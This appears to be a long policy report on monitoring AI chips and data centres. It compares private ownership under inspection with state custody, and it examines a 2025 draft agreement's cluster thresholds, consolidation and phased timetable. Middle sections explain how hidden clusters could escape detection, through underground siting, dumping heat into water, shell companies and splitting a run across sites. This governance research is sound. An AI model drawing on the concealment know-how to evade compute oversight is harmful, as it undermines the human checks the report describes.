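# Private ownership of AI data centres under government oversight, or state custody of the chips: which arrangement supports monitoring

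## Who owns AI chips, who runs them, and what a monitor needs to know

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised computer chips, with the power lines, cooling plant and network cables that keep them working. Companies use data centres to develop AI systems and run them for customers, and private firms own most of the chips. A government that wants to know what a large collection of chips is doing has two broad options. It can leave the chips with their owners and monitor them, or take physical control of the chips. The word "ownership" describes this difference only loosely, because half a dozen parties may share ownership of a single modern data centre.

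### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs a great many multiplications and additions at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, called TPUs.

The chips do two kinds of work. *Training* produces a model by processing a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs are good. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of developing a model that uses the most computing power, while deployment can mean running many copies at once.

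The same chips can usually either train AI models or run them to answer questions, so a monitor who has counted the chips in a data centre still does not know which job they are doing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its computing power about evenly between inference (running models) and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip numbers from company disclosures, analysts' reports and satellite images, and most of the figures below are its estimates.

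The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Analysts measure other chips in H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

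*Article II* of a draft international agreement of 2025 defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speed. The choice matters little in most cases, because a chip usually performs twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. US export rules use a measure that accounts for this trade-off, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 times 16, or 15,840. These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

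### The layers of ownership at one site

Abilene, Texas, has one of the largest AI data centres in the world, an eight-building campus that is part of the Stargate construction programme. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives it about 1.02 million H100-equivalents as of November 2026, 824 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Sixteen H100s working at half their rated 8-bit speed would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If every chip at Abilene worked on that run at half speed, which is a generous assumption, it would take about a quarter of an hour.

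The company Lancium found the land for the campus and provides the power infrastructure, but has no further role (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). A second company, Crusoe, designs, builds and operates the data centre. Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl jointly sponsored the first two buildings (Crusoe, 2024). Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure later extended their joint venture to a $15 billion scheme for the whole campus (Crusoe, 2025). According to The Decoder, the software company Oracle leases the site for 15 years. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

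| Layer | Who holds it at Abilene | What that party is placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power supply | Lancium | How much electricity the site can draw |
| Finance for the buildings | Blue Owl's funds, Primary Digital Infrastructure, Crusoe | Who leases the site, and for how long |
| Day-to-day running of the buildings | Crusoe | Who and what goes in and out, and how much power and cooling each hall needs |
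| Title to the chips | Oracle | Which chips are there and which customer has them |
| Use | OpenAI | What the chips compute |

The right-hand column is inferred from each party's role, and the contracts may change some of it. But it shows why a monitor cannot simply go to "the owner". Crusoe is the operator of the buildings, meaning that it runs them day to day. Oracle is the host, meaning that it lets a customer use its chips over a network. Neither necessarily knows what OpenAI is training.

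The parties also do not always make the arrangement public. In *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis identified the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler", meaning one of the companies with the largest data-centre fleets. In an earlier entry in its list of supercomputers, Epoch AI expected a further intermediary, with Oracle leasing the cluster to Microsoft and Microsoft renting it to OpenAI.

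Outsiders have nevertheless learned a lot about Abilene, one of the most closely watched sites anywhere. Epoch AI followed the construction using satellite and drone images, permit applications and a model that estimates power use from the cooling equipment on the roofs. On 10 September 2026 Oracle confirmed that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. It gave no date for the other two, which account for a quarter of the campus's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that they would be running by November, but even at such a closely watched site it had to base that estimate on how long an earlier building had taken.

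### Who owns the world's AI computing power

By Epoch AI's count, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a total of about 20 million.

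"Owned" is an informal label here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some of the chips counted under a technology company are co-owned by outside investors, through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose, and that others are collateral for loans. Few monitoring schemes account for a lender that forecloses on a data centre.

The picture changes again if one asks who *uses* the chips. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers in December 2025:

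| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
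| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

Together these come to about 6 million, less than a third of the world's total. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or handles tasks such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see. Two of the three largest users, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they depend on.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Counted by owner instead of location, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up a third of China's total. It also doesn't show how much the Chinese state controls, because it counts chips sold to companies based in mainland China, whoever controls those companies.

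Countries other than the United States have few AI chips to monitor or seize. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The US government could therefore choose either oversight of private owners or state custody, and a deal with five companies would cover most of the hardware. The Italian government can neither inspect nor take custody of chips located in Texas, even if Italian citizens use them.

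The split between public and private owners is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that the private share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines, such as Summit in the United States. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. The data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of these estimates, cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, so the 80% figure is rough. It is also more than a year old, and if the two growth rates have held, the public share has shrunk since.

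Any census of chips also goes out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the amount of new computing power manufacturers add each quarter doubles about every nine months.

### Why monitor chips at all

Regulators have reason to monitor chips because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them easier to regulate: large collections of them are detectable, a government can exclude people from using them, their computing power is easy to measure, and very few firms can make them.

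Governments have different reasons for monitoring AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of its best chips to China since 2022 and wants to know whether the restrictions are working. Other governments worry about what someone might train. The draft agreement of 2025 aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it describes as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft would ban large training runs, but it would explicitly let private owners keep ownership of their chips if they accept monitoring.

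Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets, and can concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. It may also miss some dangerous models, because some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little computing power, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for any given ability. For these reasons, they would not monitor small collections of chips.

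### Oversight, custody and the mixtures between them

*Private ownership under oversight* means a company keeps ownership and use of its chips, while a public authority inspects and monitors the facility. *State custody* means a government physically holds and controls the chips, whether its own staff or a contractor runs them.

Legal title to a chip is separate from custody of it. A government could hold chips at a site it controls while the companies that bought them keep title and collect rent. A ministry could also buy a thousand chips and leave them in the custody of a cloud company, at that company's data centre.

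Many arrangements fall between private ownership and state custody. Companies already keep their own machines in buildings run by others, which is called colocation, and a state body could run such a building. Companies also use remote access to work on chips they don't possess. With both, the owner of a small cluster could move it into a monitored building and keep using it from the office. State investment also blurs the line between public and private ownership. Epoch AI's list of supercomputers marks several planned sites as "Public/Private", including Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi and the Saudi company Humain's project. A government with shares in such a company has a say in how it is run, but shares alone do not place inspectors in the data centre.

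### Five tasks and two audiences

"Monitoring" covers at least five different jobs, and an arrangement can be good at one and poor at another.

1. *Locate the chips.* The giant sites are easy to find. But the 60-odd very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 accounted for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, as Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported from Epoch AI's data. The remainder sits in places that draw less attention.

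2. *Keep them in place.* Chips travel. One estimate has more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Trade statistics give a hint of the routes: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) examines technical methods for checking where a chip is after its sale.

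3. *Identify the users.* Because so many developers rent, the name on the invoice for the chips is often the wrong name. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, now rents capacity to that developer's rivals Anthropic and Google.

4. *Establish what the chips compute.* A monitor needs to tell training from inference, and a permitted training run from a forbidden one, which means at least knowing how many FLOP went into it. This is the hardest of the five, since the evidence consists of code and data that the user has good commercial reasons to hide.

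5. *Stop a forbidden use.* Somebody has to be able to close the account, cut the power or remove the machines, and to do it before the project is finished.

Physical possession helps most with the first two tasks and the last, because a government that holds the chips knows where they are and can switch them off. Possession helps less with the third and fourth. If the government lets companies keep using the chips remotely, it becomes a host and must find out who its customers are and what they are running, much as Oracle would.

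The evidence a monitor needs also depends on who must be convinced. A domestic authority, such as an American regulator who wants to know what happens at Abilene, can demand records, send inspectors and take a company to court. An outside verifier, meaning a foreign state or an international body, has only the access that an agreement grants it and whatever it can observe from a distance. Oracle's customer records might satisfy the regulator but would do little to convince a Chinese official, who would have to consider that Oracle and the American government might have drawn them up together.

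It is also not always obvious which government counts as "domestic". *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of firms headquartered in a country from the activities on its soil, and finds that the two can differ widely. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam-based companies hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activities is enough by itself to give a government control. When an American company runs chips in Abu Dhabi, the US government has authority over the company and the UAE government has authority over the building, and each may need the other's help to learn how the chips are being used.

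## How a privately owned data centre becomes a monitored one

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for bringing private data centres under monitoring. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The paper includes the full text of the draft agreement of 2025, with a commentary on each article. No government has adopted the agreement, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Nobody has tried the procedure at a real data centre, so one can judge it only by its arithmetic and by what researchers know about finding chips.

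*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international rules on AI. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to gather their chips in monitored facilities.

### From declaration to inspection

Each state that joins would be responsible for ensuring that every covered chip cluster on its territory, meaning any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, is in a facility the state has declared. It would send these declarations to the Coalition Technical Body, a new international office that initially answers to the United States and China.

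Suppose a company in a member state owns a data centre with 20,000 H100s. The company reports the chips to its own government, which declares the building to the technical body. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the government must also submit a register of all its covered clusters, which it must then update at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and any serial numbers, and the network links between them.

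Inspectors then check that the chips on the register are in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest method, which needs no new technology. Inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips, while cameras and perimeter controls make sure that none leave between visits. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They would at first have continuous access to the chips, because they must also verify what the chips compute and the authors do not trust today's on-chip security to tell them. A state that suspects an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection there.

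The member states do this monitoring themselves, and the technical body coordinates them. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to insist on gathering their own evidence. A web version of the draft, which accompanies the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, instead gives the work to an international agency and the domestic government together.

Once the chips are on the register, the company must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any transfer, at home or abroad, and get its approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency the company can move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. A broken chip counts as a working chip until the technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could declare a thousand chips defective and repair them somewhere else.

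Governments have taken most of these steps in other fields. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other inventories of their large warships and announced replacements. Some industries also routinely have permanent inspection of private firms. American meat producers, for example, may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Scher and colleagues cite both cases and rightly add that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it would work for AI.

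### Why the limit is 16 chips

Owners of up to 16 H100-equivalents could keep them anywhere. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit their limits on training. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

The time a run takes is its size divided by the number of operations the chips perform per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data, so the authors assume half that speed, about 990 trillion. Sixteen chips can therefore perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second and finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred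 times larger and takes 731 days. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table. The last column shows when clusters above each size would be monitored under the authors' phased timetable.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Larger clusters under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
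| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |

An owner who trained with 16-bit numbers would need about twice as long.

So 16 chips can pass the lower threshold in about a week without anyone knowing. The paper allows this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The limit is meant to make the forbidden run impractical for anyone with only 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 100 chips, the same run takes less than four months.

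The register is also of little use without inspectors. By the same arithmetic, any cluster of more than about 130 chips could finish a forbidden run in the 90 days between updates. Inspectors can check the chips they find against the register, but only people and cameras on site could catch a diversion in time.

An owner might try to stay under the limit by splitting up a cluster, and the definition covers some of the obvious ways of doing this. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building crosses it. Chips in different buildings count together if the connection between them carries more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres, or if they work jointly on one task. There is also a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, so ten chips as fast as an H100 but with 140 gigabytes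 each would need monitoring. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread one training run over many small unmonitored clusters.

Other proposals set much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that would start licensing at 10^17 operations per second, about 100 H100s at 16-bit speed, and one by Anthony Aguirre that would start at 10^18, about 1,000 H100s. Both would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement. A higher limit is easier to police because inspectors only have to find larger clusters.

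### Which sites stay and which move

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it is if engineers can fit it with monitoring equipment and secure it against theft and tampering. It could keep serving customers during that work. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a larger monitored building, where their owners would keep ownership and use them remotely.

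The difference comes from the number of sites. One team of inspectors can watch 10,000 chips in one building, but the same chips in clusters of 100 would need a hundred teams. The draft therefore forbids states to spread their chips over more places than anyone can monitor. Moving a large site would also achieve little. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so whoever moved them would first have to find or build another hall with that much power and cooling, and inspectors could then monitor the same chips there.

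Scher and colleagues do not say what should happen to clusters of between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. Under their timetable, these clusters would be monitored by Day 10. As with any cluster, the chips would have to leave a building that engineers cannot secure, and the technical body could order further consolidation. A cluster of 5,000 chips might therefore stay where it is or have to move, depending on the building. A real agreement would have to settle this, because detection from outside begins to fail for clusters of about this size.

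### Finding the clusters

Owners who obey the law will report their chips. Scher and colleagues rate methods of searching for unreported chips by the size of cluster each can find. The ratings are based on their judgement, not on measurements. This table includes only the methods they consider very useful.

| H100-equivalents | For a domestic authority | For a foreign verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite and aerial images, interviews | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite and aerial images, electricity data, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
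| 1,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, purchase and storage schemes, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Mandatory reporting, purchase and storage schemes, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

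Satellite images appear in both columns at 10,000 chips but not at 1,000. At 1,000 chips or fewer, a foreign verifier depends on documents and on people inside the country.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites fail to spot smaller data centres because they don't stand out from their surroundings. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which takes cooling towers or large chiller plants to remove. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building is conspicuous. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample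 and missed all four below. The sample is tiny, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better.

These results apply to owners who are not trying to hide their data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to defeat each method. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out. Buyers could use shell companies. The methods work better together, since a site that is invisible from above still needs chips, technicians and money. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

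Public data give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership estimates from Epoch AI, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents have a named corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of those 3.4 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, which would leave on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

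Finding out where the chips are is harder than finding out who owns them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Coverage had grown quickly from the 13 American sites and about 15% with which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* began. Most of the remaining 56% is probably in buildings that nobody has surveyed yet, rather than in secret ones.

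Still, a million chips is large next to the draft's thresholds. One percent of them, or 10,000 chips, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Smuggled chips are the most worrying part, because their owners already have reason to avoid attention. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. They don't explain how they derived that range, but Tavenner reported an estimate within it, of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025.

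A state could also spread its hidden chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a government could conceal a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters could share a training run that needs 100,000 chips. The slower connections between sites would make the run 30% more expensive, which a state that had decided to break an agreement could afford.

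A government has better sources than Epoch AI, starting with manufacturers' sales records. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census of existing chips based on such records. They think it could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. But they consider it very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists, because a government can press its companies to falsify the records. State custody would not remove this difficulty, because a government could leave some chips undeclared whether it declared the others as private property or as its own.

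### Following new chips from the factory

Newly made chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports fewer than two dozen factories for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. The main complication is China's own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

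Under the draft, monitoring starts when a factory makes the logic chip and the memory, and continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the finished chip is in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Member states may sell chips to each other with a presumption of approval. Sales to non-members face a presumption of denial, and sales of chip-making machines need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a machine can keep making chips for years after its buyer leaves the agreement. The two governments could also cap yearly production.

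Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry of production volumes, specifications and sales. Such a registry would show who first bought a chip, but the chip may change hands several times before anyone plugs it in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an auditor could trace a chip through contracts, bills of lading, shipping manifests and the receiving site's intake records. Tracing every chip would not be feasible because the trail runs through server makers, distributors and resellers in several countries, so the paper proposes tracing a random sample. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

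Random sampling is better at detecting large diversions than small ones. If somebody has diverted a share *f* of all chips, a random sample of *n* chips contains none of the diverted ones with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 200,000 chips (1%) have been diverted from a stock of 20 million, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 20,000 have been diverted, the chance falls to 26%. Auditors would have to trace about 60,000 chips to have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 1,000. These figures assume that the auditors can recognise false papers.

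Scher and colleagues argue that tracking the production of new chips does not remove the need to search for old ones. New chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Ten thousand hidden H100s can complete the same training run however many monitored chips exist.

### The time a phased roll-out leaves for hiding chips

Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters, and an appendix sets out a phased timetable. On Day 1, domestic officials and foreign inspectors go to every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly to stop anyone from removing chips. They reach clusters above 1,000 by Day 10 and those above 100 by Day 100. For clusters between 16 and 100, the work runs into the second year, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline.

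Both depend on preparation. The authors assume that before the agreement takes effect, governments will have located the clusters above 1,000, trained staff, and prepared buildings for the relocated chips. Without that, 120 days would be very short, since the authors say some states may first have to build new data-centre capacity.

Monitoring would start with the largest sites because they hold most of the chips and could break the training limit fastest. On a curve fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a small share of clusters holds most of the computing power. That dataset is far from complete and probably misses small clusters most often, but the basic pattern is still believable, given that five companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

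But the dates give the larger clusters in each group far more time than they need for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Each date falls close to the time the smallest cluster in its group would need. For example, 1,000 chips need 11.7 days, and inspectors arrive by Day 10. A cluster of 900 chips could finish such a run in 13 days but might not come under monitoring until Day 100, by which time it could have completed seven runs.

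This is less alarming than it sounds, because the training ban and the duty to report apply from the first day, so the owner would be breaking the law, and the resulting models would be no larger than some that already exist. A more lasting danger is that somebody uses the hundred days to hide chips, which would remain useful for years. Scher and colleagues admit that a phased approach gives states more opportunity to hide them. They compare this approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

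A shorter deadline would not help much if inspectors cannot find the small clusters. Strictly enforcing the duty to report chips, with serial numbers, at the start and visiting the small sites later would help more. An owner who wanted to hide chips would then have to lie in the first week, and a sales record could expose the lie at any time afterwards.

### Consolidation without government ownership

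Scher and colleagues require consolidation because they see no other way to monitor today's chips, and the only alternative would be to destroy them. Remote checks are not secure enough, and an owner could refuse the software update that installs them. Inspectors therefore need physical access, so they must know where the chips are and have few enough sites to visit. Chips in a few known places are also easier to switch off if a state breaks the agreement.

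None of these reasons depends on who owns the chips. Scher and Thiergart had argued a year earlier that centralising chips makes verification easier because of their location, regardless of who owns or uses them. They also advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where a government would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Some forms of state custody could therefore make a foreign verifier's work harder.

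Private ownership also makes the plan cheaper and easier to accept. A large data centre can keep running existing AI models for its customers, and the government does not have to buy it. Governments could offer to buy small clusters, or give their owners subsidised electricity in a monitored building. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. The authors mention compulsory purchase as one possible legal route in the United States, but most of their plan would work without it.

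The argument is convincing for chips that inspectors can see. But private ownership leaves the owner's staff in charge of the building, so inspectors have to guard against the people who know it best. The draft addresses this with permanent inspectors, cameras and seals, which cost money for as long as the agreement lasts.

Small owners would bear more of the burden than large ones. A company with 20,000 chips would get inspectors and cameras, while a university with a single cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips would have to give up possession of it. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work on machines they never see. That is reasonable for a start-up whose engineers already work remotely, but less so for a hospital that has promised to keep patient records on its own premises, or for a laboratory that experiments on the hardware itself. Scher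 and colleagues do not estimate what moving the chips would cost or how many owners it would affect.

That number would also grow. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys rises by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $300,000 two years later, and more laboratories and small firms would cross the limit without spending more. To soften the change, Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for small owners who place their chips in large data centres, and cheap public computing so that universities need not buy chips. A government could do both without an international agreement.

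### How better algorithms shrink the safe cluster

The limit of 16 chips is based on the algorithms of 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, the monitoring limit would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. It would be about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single H100 after two and a half.

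On that trend, the equivalent limit at the end of 2026 would be about five chips, so a standard server with eight H100s would need monitoring. Under the phased timetable, inspectors would not finish registering the last clusters of 16 chips until the second year, and by then they would have to start looking for clusters of two.

Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. Another jump of that size would lower the safe limit from 16 chips to two with little warning. They add that AI systems that automate research could make progress faster than the historical rate.

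Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower the limit at once for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. But lowering the limit does not make small clusters easier to find, and the search methods are already weak at 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of such an agreement most likely to fail first as the limit falls. They expect inspectors to keep control of the chips inside monitored facilities even at lower limits, though at greater cost.

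Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well as the chips. They acknowledge that this is controversial and call it unfortunate but necessary. They expect that without it, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their case for leaving chips in private hands therefore depends on a second system of oversight, for researchers. Government ownership of the data centres would not remove the need for it, because a government that had taken over every cluster above 16 chips would still have to lower that limit as training methods improved.

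## What a cloud host can see and refuse

A laboratory that moves its small cluster into a monitored building and works on it from the office is in much the same position as OpenAI at Abilene, using chips in somebody else's data centre. The company that runs the data centre already keeps records, mostly for billing, and can cut a customer off. A regulator can therefore get some of the monitoring done through that company without owning any chips. How much it can get done this way depends on how much of the software the customer controls, because greater customer control leaves the host able to see less.

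### Five ways of using somebody else's chips

This table starts with the arrangement in which the host sees least. The rows on whole and virtual machines draw on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could oversee AI developers through the companies that rent them chips. The other rows describe common commercial practice, though individual contracts differ.

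| What the customer gets | Who controls the software | Records the host has | What the host can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation: space, power and cooling for the customer's own machines | The customer | Contract, entry log, power use, amount of internet traffic if the host supplies the connection | Power, connection, entry to the building |
| Whole machines ("bare metal") | The customer | Type and number of chips, hours rented, power use, traffic between machines | The machines, the network, the account |
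| Virtual machines | The customer, on top of a layer run by the host | Chips, hours, power and traffic, and often how busy each chip is | Any virtual machine, the account |
| Managed training | Mostly the host | The model, the amount of data and the length of each job | A single training job |
| A finished model | The host | Requests and answers, for as long as the contract lets the host keep them | A single request |

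In colocation, the operator of the building is mainly a landlord. Its staff see cabinets arrive and can read the electricity meter, but they don't log in to the machines. They know which chips are inside only if the owner tells them or an inspector looks.

A host that rents out whole machines bought the chips itself, so it knows their type and number. The customer installs all the software, including the operating system, but the host still controls the network. Network traffic can indicate that machines are training one model together, because they normally exchange results constantly when they do.

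With virtual machines, the host runs software called a hypervisor underneath the customer's operating system. The hypervisor lets several customers with small jobs share one computer. Developers of large models usually have their computers to themselves, so for them it mainly handles security and network settings. The host can also use the hypervisor to stop a job. Technically, the host could use it to read the customer's memory too, but contracts and internal rules restrict this. Heim and colleagues report that hosts look at customers' code and data only with permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law compels them.

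In managed training, the customer supplies data and settings, and the host's software runs the training. The host therefore knows that the job is training and can work out in advance how much computation it will need. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, give the usual rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens needs 6 × 7×10^9 × 10^12 = 4.2×10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval under the draft agreement of 2025. But many managed services also accept the customer's own code, in which case the host knows less.

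Some cloud customers can only send requests to a finished model and receive answers. Heim and colleagues left this form of access out of their study, but it has become harder to ignore. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a smaller model can match a larger one if it uses more computing power on each answer, so a regulator who counts only training FLOP will miss some of what makes a system capable. The paper includes oversight of cloud services among the remedies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hosts could keep records and check identities for these customers too, but that the practical work is different. A training customer is typically a large company that books chips for a long job, whereas requests to a finished model are small, arrive in huge numbers, and often come from other programs. Commercial products already exist for fifteen of the twenty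 ways of overseeing inference that Ansari rates, but none of the twenty is adequate if the host is itself a well-resourced state.

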